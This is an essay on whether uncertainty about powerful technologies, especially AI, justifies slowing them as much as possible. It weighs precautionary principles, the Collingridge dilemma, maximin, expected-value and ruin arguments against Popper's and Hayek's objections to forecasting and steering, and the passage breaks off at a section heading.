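# Does uncertainty about powerful technologies justify slowing them as much as possible?

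## What the question is, and the terms it needs

How fast a society should take up powerful new technologies is an old question in the philosophy and governance of technology. People have asked it about nuclear power, industrial chemicals and the car, and they now ask it most insistently about artificial intelligence (AI). The question is hard because nobody can say in detail what such a technology will do once millions of people use it. Some people conclude from this that society should go slowly, while others conclude that it should stop acting as if it can steer the technology.

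*Maximal slowing*, the extreme form of the advice to go slowly, is the thesis that people should develop and deploy an unpredictable, consequential technology as slowly as they can. The rival *anti-steering view* holds that the same unpredictability undermines attempts to forecast a technology's effects, and to direct or delay the technology based on those forecasts.

The bloggers Tyler Cowen, an economist, and Scott Alexander have had nearly this argument about AI. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen pointed out that when the printing press was introduced, nobody had any real idea of the changes it would bring. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about every specific scenario for AI and concluded that "we should take the plunge". Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy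 in the title is inferring "it'll be fine" from "we can't predict anything about it".

Cowen and Alexander both base their recommendations partly on forecasts they believe they can make, though, and not on ignorance alone. Cowen maintains that the stability of recent decades is ending whatever anyone does about AI, and that waiting would give China the lead. Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%.

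### Three separate claims

People on both sides tend to run three claims together:

1. The effects of a new technology are unpredictable.
2. Unpredictability favours delay.
3. Somebody can achieve delay, and can direct it to a useful end.

Unpredictability is a matter of degree. Cowen allows that people can forecast the short term, if imperfectly. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, many environmental risks of new inventions come from flows of energy and materials that scientists already understand. For example, an engineer may not know how a new kind of engine will change cities but still know quite well what its exhaust will do to lungs.

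Uncertainty about a technology is not enough to justify delaying it, because people who don't know what it will do also don't know that the world would be safer without it. The argument for delay needs another premise, such as that the worst results of going ahead are worse than the worst results of holding back, or that people will learn something they can act on if they wait.

Whether anyone can delay a technology depends on politics and institutions. Cowen thinks nobody can, at least for AI, and writes that "ongoing stasis" is not an option. Which developers a rule slows matters as much as whether it achieves delay. A rule that slows careful developers but not careless ones could leave everyone worse off, even though it produces delay.

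The case for maximal slowing depends on all three claims. The anti-steering view accepts unpredictability and uses it to argue against the other two. But unpredictability is also a problem for both positions. Slowing a technology has its own effects, which may be as hard to foresee as those of the technology. People who would leave it alone are also making a choice whose results they cannot foresee.

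### Risk, uncertainty and ways of learning

In everyday speech a risk is any chance of harm, but decision theorists use the word more narrowly. People face *risk* when they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as with a bet on a fair die. They face *deep uncertainty* when they do not know the probabilities, and perhaps not the outcomes either, as when they consider emigrating to a country they have never visited.

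The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which is why many writers speak of Knightian uncertainty. Others, including Cowen, prefer "radical uncertainty". Knight did not count measurable chances as uncertainty, because they do not stop people from planning.

Philosophers often also distinguish uncertainty from ignorance. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, "uncertainty" covers cases where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot give them precise probabilities, and "ignorance" covers cases where they cannot complete the list. A cautious rule such as "choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad" requires a list of outcomes to compare, and the list for a really new technology may omit the worst one. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the research organisation RAND, extends "uncertainty"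 to cases where experts or stakeholders cannot agree on how a system works or how to value its outcomes.

A step is *irreversible* if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would be extremely difficult or expensive. Felling an old oak is irreversible because a replacement would take longer than a lifetime to grow. Irreversibility creates *option value*, which is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. A traveller who pays extra for a refundable ticket is buying option value. Delay can also be irreversible, as when a patient dies before a treatment arrives.

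The value of an open option depends on how people learn. *Learning by waiting* means finding out about a technology's dangers through time and research, without wider use, as a house buyer does by holding off until a surveyor has looked at the roof. *Learning by doing* means finding out only by building or using the thing, as people learn whether new boots rub by walking in them. The two are easy for a single person to confuse. A shopper who waits for reviews before buying a phone seems to learn by waiting, but the reviews exist because other people bought the phone, and there would be none if the whole society waited.

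*Resilience* is the capacity to detect, absorb and repair harms that nobody foresaw. A household with six months' savings has some resilience, because the money can help with a lost job or a burst pipe. In an article for Econlib, an online economics library, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and the software engineer Adam Wildavsky contrast resilience with anticipation, the attempt to prevent harm before it happens. Anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how probable it is and what would prevent it without making things worse. The Wildavskys think this is often impossible to know. Resilience requires less foresight but more resources, including wealth, knowledge, energy and organisation, so it depends on growth. It also requires that the harm leave people with enough to recover, which is uncertain when a technology is unpredictable.

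### Weak and strong precaution

The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules for acting on dangers that science has not yet confirmed. It grew partly out of cases such as asbestos, where proof of the link to lung disease came too late to prevent a great deal of harm.

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the usual example of a weak form. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for putting off "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. This removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it does not oblige anyone to act. A government can still refuse because the damage would be minor or the remedy too expensive.

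The strong form of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, scholars, activists and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting and published the participants' statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under the statement, when an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The proponent of the activity, rather than the public, "should bear the burden of proof". This form drops the requirements that the threat be serious or irreversible and that the measures be cost-effective. The participants wanted to shift the burden because they believed existing policy gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left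 victims to prove what had harmed them.

That burden becomes very heavy under deep uncertainty. SEHN explains it as a duty to vouch for an activity's harmlessness, and nobody can honestly vouch for a technology whose effects nobody can foresee. On a strict reading, the technology stays off the market for as long as the uncertainty lasts, which is close to maximal slowing. The statement doesn't go quite that far, since it leaves the precautionary measures unspecified and asks for an open examination of "the full range of alternatives, including no action". The Rio wording supports maximal slowing much less, because "cost-effective" requires the comparison that "as slowly as possible" leaves out. Critics have called precautionary principles vague, paralysing and unscientific, but how far those criticisms apply depends a good deal on which form the critics have in mind.

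### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem of timing that writers on technology policy have cited ever since. To avoid harm from a technology, people must know that it does or will do harm, and they must be able to change it. Collingridge argued that they seldom have both the knowledge and the ability at once. Early in a technology's development, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences to warrant controlling" that development. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (both quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

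Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now everyone knows the harms, but change is slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, attributes this difficulty to interdependence, because people who alter one established technology have to alter many others that have grown up around it. The UCLA article adds a political reason, that a widely used technology gains constituencies with an interest in keeping it.

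Croy also sets the dilemma out as a formal argument, in roughly these steps:

- People try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences early or by reacting to them as they unfold.
- Early prediction fails because it is unreliable.
- Late reaction fails because the technology has become rigid.
- Therefore the attempt at control fails either way.

It is easy to see why both sides cite this. Those who favour early restraint stress the rigidity, and say that a society which waits for proof will get it too late. *The Sentience Readiness Index*, a paper of March 2026, *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), is

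 a case in point. It treats waiting for proof of AI consciousness, before building any capacity to govern it, as just the kind of delay Collingridge warned about. Opponents of steering stress the early ignorance. If not enough is known to warrant control, then whatever regulators choose at that stage is a guess. They can also point to the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to outrun the law, which Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology policy blog, treats as much the same thing as the dilemma.

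Collingridge drew neither conclusion. His 1980 book advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes can be found quickly and fixed cheaply. Genus and Stirling explain that in practice this means keeping several technical options alive, favouring low fixed costs, and being wary of large units with long lead times, such as nuclear power stations or the space shuttle. This advice concerns the form of a technology more than its speed, because small, reversible steps can follow one another quickly and a technology that arrives slowly can still become impossible to change. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends that policymakers have the resources to act early and rules that respond quickly to changing conditions.

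Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. In complete ignorance, we may as well choose at random. The objection counts against maximal slowing too, because delay also has drawbacks. Croy answers that knowledge comes in degrees. People in 1990 could not foresee every effect of electric cars, but they could foresee far more than people in 1908 could about the car. Experience since the 1970s supports this. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, it refutes the claim that control is futile, although the tension between knowledge and control is real and widespread.

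How much slowing a technology helps depends largely on where the missing knowledge comes from. If research can supply it, slowing the technology's spread lets the knowledge arrive before the technology becomes entrenched. But when the knowledge can come only from use, slowing use also slows the evidence, and the technology may be almost as entrenched by the time the evidence arrives. Even then, legislators and courts would have more time to respond to each piece of evidence.

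### From a ban to no restraint

Between forbidding a technology and leaving it alone there are several policies, and they restrict different things.

| Policy | What developers may do | What lifts the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Neither build nor deploy the technology | Nothing |
| Pause | Go no further for the time being | A date, or a condition such as evidence of safety |
| Pacing | Keep developing, within a limit on how fast capabilities grow | A decision to raise the limit |
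| Staged release | Develop freely, but deploy to a few users first | Good results at each stage |
| No restraint | Develop and deploy at will | There is nothing to lift |

Proposals to pause AI development vary in length and in what would end them. *The Sentience Readiness Index* mentions a narrower proposal, for a global moratorium until 2050 on "synthetic phenomenology", the creation of artificial conscious experience.

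"As much as possible" has no fixed row in this table. Under maximal slowing people still develop the technology, so it falls just short of a permanent ban. It means the longest pause that anybody can enforce or, if no pause can be enforced, the tightest pacing. Two people who accept the thesis can therefore recommend quite different policies because they disagree about what is enforceable. Unlike other advocates of caution, they have no stopping point before that limit. Someone who wants a two-year pause for safety tests thinks that further delay after that would do more harm than good, whereas a believer in maximal slowing would extend the pause to a third year if that were possible.

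The anti-steering view lies near the other end. It undermines the case for restrictions based on forecasts, but leaves room for courts to award damages after harm has happened and for spending on resilience.

We can use philosophical arguments and formal models to test whether, and how much, unpredictability favours delay. We can test how unpredictable the effects are, and whether anyone can delay a technology and make use of the delay, by looking at past forecasts, technologies that people have slowed, and experience with AI systems in use.

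## Arguments that not knowing calls for caution

Uncertainty alone does not justify delay, and four arguments each add a premise intended to justify it. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to bad outcomes compared with good ones.

### Giving the worse forecast more weight

The philosopher Hans Jonas made an early version of the argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Scholars generally regard the book as the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, as Dinneen notes in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (2014), although Jonas never used the term.

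Jonas's first premise is that modern technology has extended the reach of human action to the whole planet and to people not yet born. In his essay *Technology and Responsibility*, he observed that all previous ethics had taken the human condition as fixed and the range of human action as narrow. His second premise, according to Theis (2019), in *The Ethics of Responsibility*, is that people have a duty to act only in ways that allow true life on earth to continue. The third is that nobody can reliably foresee technology's effects. Jonas concluded that when forecasts conflict, people should give "greater heed" to the prophecy of doom than to the hopeful one.

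The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which implies that ignoring a true alarm is worse than heeding a false one. People who heed a false alarm lose some benefits but may be able to collect them later, whereas they may not get a second chance after ignoring a true one.

Jonas never said how much more heed to give predictions of doom than predictions of bliss, as Turner and Hartzell point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004). His rule is therefore compatible with both a brief pause and a permanent ban.

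Critics and defenders also disagree about whether the rule concerns belief or action. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that people who systematically discount reassuring evidence will end up with a distorted picture of the world. Defenders answer that the rule is for regulators, who are trying to avoid harm, and that scientists should go on weighing evidence evenly. This seems right to me, but it turns the argument into one about stakes, since a regulator can believe that a danger is unlikely and still act against it because the harm would be so great.

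Jonas also thought it unjust to mock alarmists when the disaster fails to arrive. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", he wrote, in a passage that Claremont Review of Books quotes in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. This is a fair defense of warnings that people acted on, but if failed predictions never count against alarmists, people cannot use alarmists' track records to decide which warnings to take seriously.

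### Choosing the least bad worst case

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a version of *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. His version applies only under certain conditions.

A small table shows how maximin works. Suppose a technology is either benign or dangerous, and a society can develop it fast or slowly. The numbers are invented and stand for how good each result would be.

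| | Technology is benign | Technology is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Fast development | 100 | −1000 |
| Slow development | 40 | 20 |

Slow development yields less if the technology is benign, because the benefits come late. If the technology is dangerous, slow development still yields 20, assuming people discover the danger in time. The worst result is −1000 for fast development and 20 for slow development, so a society that follows maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst result, goes slowly.

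Maximin is a poor rule for everyday choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Under maximin people must take the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore borrows conditions from John Rawls, the political philosopher who used maximin in his theory of justice:

1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
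2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options they would reject have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Gardiner argues that maximin is reasonable when all four conditions hold. His everyday example is buying insurance. He thinks most people also accept the rule for climate change but disagree about whether the conditions are met.

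The second condition is the hardest for a powerful technology to satisfy, because people usually want such technologies for gains that matter to them. If a score of 20 means a secure and comfortable life for everyone, people might not mind much about missing out on 100. But if the difference between 20 and 100 includes cures for fatal diseases, they will mind a great deal, and Gardiner's case for maximin no longer applies.

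Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects instead that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that many rules agree on it, which leaves people with little guidance when those conditions don't fully hold. One such rule is *minimax regret*, which minimises the largest shortfall from what one could have had. A society that goes slowly misses out on 60 if the technology is benign, while one that goes fast misses out on 1020 if it is dangerous. Minimax regret therefore favours going slowly, as maximin does. Treating the two states as equally likely and taking averages also favours going slowly, with 30 for slow and −450 for fast.

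In other cases cautious rules conflict. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that iron acetate might save. The lake's death would score −12 and the chemical's side effects −5. Maximin, which compares the worst outcome of each option, favors doing nothing, because the worst outcome is −12 without the chemical and −17 with it. Minimax regret, which compares how much each option could fall short of the best choice, favors adding the chemical. Doing nothing could fall short by 7 if the chemical would have saved the lake, while adding it could fall short by at most 5. Both rules are cautious, so advice to "be cautious" doesn't settle what to do with the lake.

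### Weighing outcomes by their probability

Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, thinks people should compare *expected values* instead of assuming the worst. An option's expected value is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, he imagines two new pesticides with one preliminary study each. Pesticide A looks very likely to cause cancer, and pesticide B shows no sign of it. Regulators who assume the worst until they have proof must treat the two alike, which is absurd. Tomasik would rather they estimated a 0.9 chance that A causes cancer and a 0.4 chance that B does, however rough the estimates, and compared the expected values.

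Let *q* be the chance that the technology in the table is dangerous. The calculation is then:

- Fast development has an expected value of 100(1 − *q*) − 1000*q*, or 100 − 1100*q*.
- Slow development has an expected value of 40(1 − *q*) + 20*q*, or 40 − 20*q*.
- Slow development is better when 1080*q* is more than 60, which means when *q* is above about 5.6%.

In this example, someone who is 90% confident that the technology is benign should still prefer to develop it slowly, because the possible loss is so much larger than the possible gain. If the chance of danger is only 1%, fast development has the higher expected value, at 89 compared with 39.8 for slow development.

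Tomasik argues that fundamentally new technologies tend to fall on the cautious side of such a threshold. His example is molecular nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom. If it works, people can use it for billions of years, so a delay loses very little of the total benefit. If it goes wrong, it could increase suffering, possibly forever. He therefore recommends going slowly and carefully. His argument also assumes, mostly implicitly, that slower development makes a permanent mistake less likely. Safety research during the delay might make that true, but delay alone would not.

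The same table shows why it matters that Jonas doesn't say how much extra weight to give the bad forecast. If people put the chance of danger at 3% and count the bad forecast double, they act as though the chance were 6% and go slowly. If they count it 1.5 times, they act as though the chance were 4.5% and go fast.

The philosopher Lara Buchak offers a principled way to choose the extra weight in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019). She argues that reasonable people differ in how much weight they give worse scenarios relative to better ones. A cautious person might, for example, square the probability of doing better than the worst case, so that a 90% chance counts as 81%. With this weighting, slow development in the table becomes the better choice once the chance of danger passes about 2.8%, half the ordinary threshold. Buchak also argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes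 to risk we don't know, such as future generations, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Unlike maximin, her approach still counts the benefits lost through precaution.

Buchak's method responds to bad outcomes more than to missing probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends this priority on the ground that aversion to risk is a better foundation for precaution than aversion to unknown odds. If this is right, the reason for caution is how bad a disaster would be, rather than ignorance of its probability. Ignorance matters because it prevents people from ruling the disaster out.

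### Risks that end the game

For the risk analyst Nassim Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and their co-authors, averaging is the wrong method when a loss is total. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue from these premises:

1. Some losses are *ruin*, meaning that nobody can recover from them. A gambler who loses his whole fortune cannot return to the table, and an extinct species cannot return at all.
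2. People who repeatedly take a small chance of ruin will almost certainly meet it in the end.
3. Anyone who thinks one such gamble reasonable has the same reason to accept the next.
4. Total ruin lasts for ever, so its cost is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh it.
5. Evidence of ruin comes too late to prevent it.

Some advocates of caution conclude that people should not take actions that could bring ruin on humanity or the living world unless those who propose them show with near certainty that the actions are safe.

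The second premise follows from arithmetic. If each gamble carries an independent chance *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* gambles is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of ruin is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in ten thousand, the total chance of ruin is about 9.5% after 1,000 gambles, about 63% after 10,000, and over 99% after 50,000. As Buchak points out, repeating an ordinary favourable bet makes a good overall result more certain, because later wins make up for earlier losses. This doesn't apply to gambles that risk ruin, because no later wins can follow it.

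The formula assumes that the risk stays the same each time and that surviving one gamble teaches people nothing about the next, but neither has to be true of a technology. If people learn from each step and halve the risk every time, starting at one in ten thousand, the total risk never exceeds one in five thousand, however many steps they take. Or if a technology has a one in ten thousand chance of being lethal on first use and is otherwise harmless, no risk remains for those who survive the first use. Taleb and colleagues would warn against assuming this, since surviving a round of Russian roulette does not show that the gun is empty. Their warning is sound when a hidden danger could strike at any time, but it does not show that ruin is inevitable in every case.

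The fourth premise is harder to accept. A tiny chance of an infinite loss has the same infinite expected loss as a large chance of one, so if slow development also carries any chance of ruin, the calculation cannot favour it. And if humanity's future is very long but finite, the loss is finite too, and people can weigh it against other things.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that doubt about scientific models should make people more cautious. Suppose ruin lies four standard deviations below the expected result on a bell curve, which gives it a chance of about 1 in 32,000. If doubt about the model widens the curve by a third, ruin is only three standard deviations away, and its chance rises to about 1 in 740. The chance of extremely good results rises equally, but people who have been ruined can't benefit from them. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary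 reasoning*, Read applies this to people who distrust climate models, arguing that their distrust is a reason to cut emissions sooner. The reasoning is good if people are unsure only about what happens when they act, but with a new technology they may be just as unsure what will happen if they hold back.

Taleb and colleagues apply this argument only to harms that could spread through a whole system, and recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for the rest. They would use that analysis for a modest amount of nuclear power, because an accident would stay local. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, because these can spread and crossbreed with wild plants.

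Whether a harm can spread is a scientific question, though, and biologists dispute the answer given by Taleb and colleagues. Parrott Lab, a crop-genetics laboratory at the University of Georgia, says their route from modified crops to worldwide famine ignores biological constraints. In a reply to another biologist, *Response to Review by Trevor Charles* (2014), Taleb and colleagues said their analysis was not a statistical one based on biological data. But the mathematics of ruin applies only if there is a way for ruin to happen, and probability theory cannot establish that a modified gene would cause it.

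### When holding back is dangerous too

Slow development has counted as safe in the table so far. A third possibility is that the world faces a separate threat, such as a pandemic, that only the new technology can avert.

| | Technology is benign | Technology is dangerous | Separate threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast development | 100 | −1000 | −50 |
| Slow development | 40 | 20 | −1000 |

Fast and slow development now both have a worst case of −1000, so maximin doesn't rank one above the other. If slow development scored −1001 under the separate threat, fast development would rank higher, and if it scored −999, slow development would. People who turned to maximin because they knew too little would therefore need to know which of two catastrophes was slightly worse.

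The other methods still give answers, but less secure ones. Minimax regret narrowly favours slow development, whose largest regret is 950, against 1020 for the alternative. The expected value comparison depends on how likely both dangers are. If the separate threat has a 5% chance, going slowly is better only if the chance that the technology is dangerous exceeds about 9.7%, up from 5.6%.

This problem underlies the best-known objection to strong precaution, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made in 2005. He defines a strong precautionary principle as one that requires governments to regulate anything that might endanger people or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. Every course of action, including regulation, carries some such risk. The principle therefore forbids both regulating and not regulating, which leaves its followers no permissible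 option. Tyler Cowen similarly replies to advocates of caution that there is no safe status quo to preserve.

The philosopher Martin Peterson formulated a rule that illustrates the paralysis. It excludes any option with a non-zero chance of an outcome below some cutoff. With a cutoff of −500, the rule excludes only fast development in the first table but both options in the second, leaving nothing to choose.

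The philosopher Neil Manson went further and asked what justifies including the table's third column. He examined the "catastrophe principle", his name for the idea that the bare possibility that an activity will cause catastrophe is enough to require a remedy. Turner and Hartzell explain that Manson compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in the Christian God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. Critics of the wager reply that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for self-interested reasons. Likewise, a precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. Slowing a technology might drive the work into secret laboratories, or leave people without a tool they turn out to need. If bare possibility is enough, anyone can add a column against any option, so the principle can't help people choose between options.

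Peterson has also argued that precautionary rules conflict with basic principles of rational choice. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) extends Peterson's results to cases where people cannot compare all the probabilities or values. One of Stewart's examples is uncertainty about whether slowing AI research would help prevent human extinction or delay great improvements in millions of lives.

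In one version of the conflict, two plans have the same 1% chance of catastrophe, but one is more likely to go well otherwise. The precautionary rule that Stewart examines permits either plan because their chances of catastrophe are equal. Common sense and a standard principle of choice favour the plan that is more likely to go well. Stewart accepts that a defender of the rule might drop the clause about equal chances, and he offers a second result for a rule without it. The conflict over these two plans is not much of a problem for a modest defender of precaution, who can compare the chances of catastrophe first and the other outcomes second. It is more serious for anyone who thinks only catastrophe counts.

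### Restoring the case for caution

One reply is to set a plausibility threshold, so that only credible dangers count. Gardiner's fourth condition does this, and Read asks for a real possibility, not just a logical one. The philosopher David Resnik suggests tests such as whether a feared danger fits with what scientists already know and whether similar things have happened before. A danger can pass these tests and still be very unlikely.

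An evidence threshold rules out most of Manson's invented catastrophes. But Turner and Hartzell point out that someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and a standard set too high would exclude the uncertain cases the principle was meant for. Steel adds that a threshold cannot guarantee an answer, because the dangers of a precaution may meet it too. If scientists have good evidence both that the technology could be dangerous and that a pandemic is coming, the principle again supports both restricting the technology and allowing it.

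The threshold also limits the argument to dangers that people can describe and give reasons to think plausible. It excludes dangers that nobody has thought of, although those are the ones that total ignorance would seem to give reason to guard against.

Another reply appeals to *proportionality*, the idea that a precaution should match the severity and plausibility of the danger. People can respond to a weakly supported danger with monitoring or research instead of a ban. This makes paralysis less likely, since milder measures usually do less harm. Steel thinks proportionality is the key to answering Sunstein but that most writers leave it too vague, because even a mild precaution could have effects bad enough to trigger the principle against it.

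He therefore divides proportionality into two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. People find a suitable version by choosing a level of safety first, and then the weakest standard of evidence that gives consistent advice.

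Steel's method can break the tie in the three-column table. Under the standard "any possible catastrophe", the principle recommends against both options, so it cannot justify going slowly. But suppose there is scientific evidence that the technology could be dangerous, and only speculation about the separate threat. Under the standard "some scientific evidence of catastrophe", the principle recommends against fast development but not slow development. If there is good evidence for both dangers, people must look for a different precaution, such as developing the pandemic defences quickly and the rest of the technology slowly. The method therefore avoids Sunstein's paralysis, but only when evidence distinguishes the dangers of acting from those of holding back.

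Taleb and colleagues answer the charge of paralysis differently. They say that crossing the road is not a risk of ruin in their sense, since one pedestrian's death does not spread to everyone else. They also distrust attempts to reduce one danger by adding another technology, and compare using genetically modified crops against famine to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. They think it is usually wiser to remove the source of a threat. This works well when people have simpler remedies, as Taleb and colleagues believe they do for hunger. It does not help in the third column, where by assumption the technology is the only remedy.

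Other defenders appeal to consent, arguing that people may play Russian roulette with their own lives but not with someone else's, however good the odds. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar build on this idea in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (2023). They accept that good decisions don't always require caution, since heroes sometimes rightly take great risks, but think caution becomes obligatory when people impose severe risks on others without their consent. This gives developers a special reason to be careful. It doesn't settle what governments should do, because people who would die without the technology haven't consented to delay either. Steel similarly points out that governments impose regulation on people, and that regulation can itself cause harm.

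### How much slowing the arguments support

None of this yet shows that a society should go as slowly as it can. We can test that claim by adding an even slower option to the two-column table, one that yields 25 whether the technology is benign or dangerous. This option yields 5 more than slow development if the technology is dangerous and 15 less if it is benign.

Plain maximin favours the slowest option, because its worst case is 25, compared with 20 for slow development. Gardiner's restricted version does not support going beyond slow development to the slowest option. Slow development has no unacceptable outcome, so his third condition fails and there is no longer a special reason to look only at the worst case. Minimax regret favours slow development, since the slowest option could mean missing out on 75. Expected value favours the slowest option only if the chance of danger is above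 75%, and slow development if it is between 5.6% and 75%.

These results depend on the assumption that slow development already prevents the catastrophe. If it left some risk, and going slower removed more of it, expected value would favour further delay until the losses from the next delay exceeded the gains. Waiting for information might also be worthwhile, which is the argument from option value. Either way, people have to estimate what each additional delay achieves, and going "as slowly as possible" means skipping that estimate.

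Jonas's rule supports some caution, but it includes no weight that would determine how much. Buchak supplies weights and sets a limit on caution, because she thinks people can be unreasonably cautious. Steel's efficiency requirement counts against maximal slowing. If a two-year pause meets the chosen level of safety, a ten-year pause with greater downsides is unjustified. His principle supports the longest available pause only when no shorter one would meet that level.

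Tomasik's argument comes closer to justifying maximal slowing than it first appears, because it could support very long delays. If a technology's benefits will last a billion years, a ten-year delay loses only about one part in a hundred million of them, so even a minute reduction in the risk of permanent failure would justify it. This assumes that people care about benefits in the distant future as much as about benefits to those alive now, some of whom will die before the delay ends. Tomasik stops short of maximal slowing because altruistic developers who wait too long may be unable to protect anyone from less scrupulous rivals. He would rather seek agreements to control the technology, modeled on arms control.

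The ruin argument calls for more than slowing technologies that risk ruin. If every use carries a fixed chance of ruin, slowing a technology only postpones the ruin. With a one in ten thousand risk per use, the cumulative chance of ruin reaches 63% in about 27 years at one use a day, and in 10,000 years at one use a year. That delay is very valuable, but by the reasoning of Taleb and colleagues, people should either not use such a technology at all or change it so that ruin is no longer possible. For technologies whose failures stay local, they allow ordinary trial and error, at whatever speed the benefits and drawbacks justify. Their main practical advice is to keep experiments small and separate so that one mistake cannot spread everywhere, and a society could follow it while innovating quickly.

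## Arguments that not knowing counts against forecasting and steering

People who keep experiments small hope to learn from mistakes they can survive. Opponents of steering value trial and error too, but they use it to argue against restrictions. They argue that if people discover what a technology does mainly by using it, officials who restrict it in advance are acting on guesses. This view is much older than the dispute over AI and owes a lot to the philosopher Karl Popper and the economist Friedrich Hayek.

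### Discoveries nobody has made yet

Popper was arguing against Marxists and others who thought that scientific laws let them foretell history, a belief he called *historicism*. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his argument from the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
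3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can support such predictions.
5. The historicists' basic aim is therefore misconceived.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper's reason for that step is that anyone who predicts a discovery in full has already made it. Anyone who could have explained in 1957 how the internet would work would already have had the idea for it. Popper found this convincing but admitted that it wasn't a proof. In 1982 he published a stricter argument that no predictor, human or machine, can scientifically predict its own future results. Roughly, a machine forecasting its own next result has to do the work that produces the result, so the forecast comes too late.

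The argument matters for technology because a technology's effects depend on later inventions. In Collingridge's example of the car, the catalytic converter later made exhaust much cleaner, but nobody had invented it in 1908.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people don't know yet, nobody can have it now, but this doesn't show how much of it there will be. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answers they don't know. The writer would bet on surprises because history has been full of them, not because logic guarantees them. People can also foresee an invention in outline. Some predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build one, and an outline like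 that may be enough to start planning.

Popper said his argument was compatible with predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. Regulators mostly need predictions of this kind, such as that fish will die if a factory releases a particular chemical into a river. He also favoured a form of steering he called "piecemeal social engineering" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*), in which reformers make small changes to institutions, see what happens and correct their mistakes. So his argument counts against anyone who claims to know where a technology will lead in fifty years, including people who are sure it will turn out well, but not against testing a product before selling it.

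### Knowledge that no regulator can collect

Hayek's argument is about knowledge that already exists but is spread among many people. His example in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) is tin. When it becomes scarce, the price rises, and thousands of users economise on it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. No planner could gather everything those users know about where they can do without tin.

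Knowledge about how a new technology can be used is spread among many people. A nurse knows which tasks on the ward a new tool would speed up, and a farmer knows which fields another wouldn't suit. If officials must approve each use first, they will decide without most of this knowledge, and some of it will never be discovered because nobody will have tried the tools.

This argument is strong against officials choosing a technology's uses but weaker against general rules. A law that makes developers pay for the damage they cause leaves the nurse and the farmer free to use what they know. Prices also convey little information about harm to outsiders, as Hayek accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), with examples such as factory smoke and deforestation. And the knowledge that matters most for a catastrophe may be held by a few specialists, or by nobody, rather than scattered among users.

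### Wildavsky on trial without error

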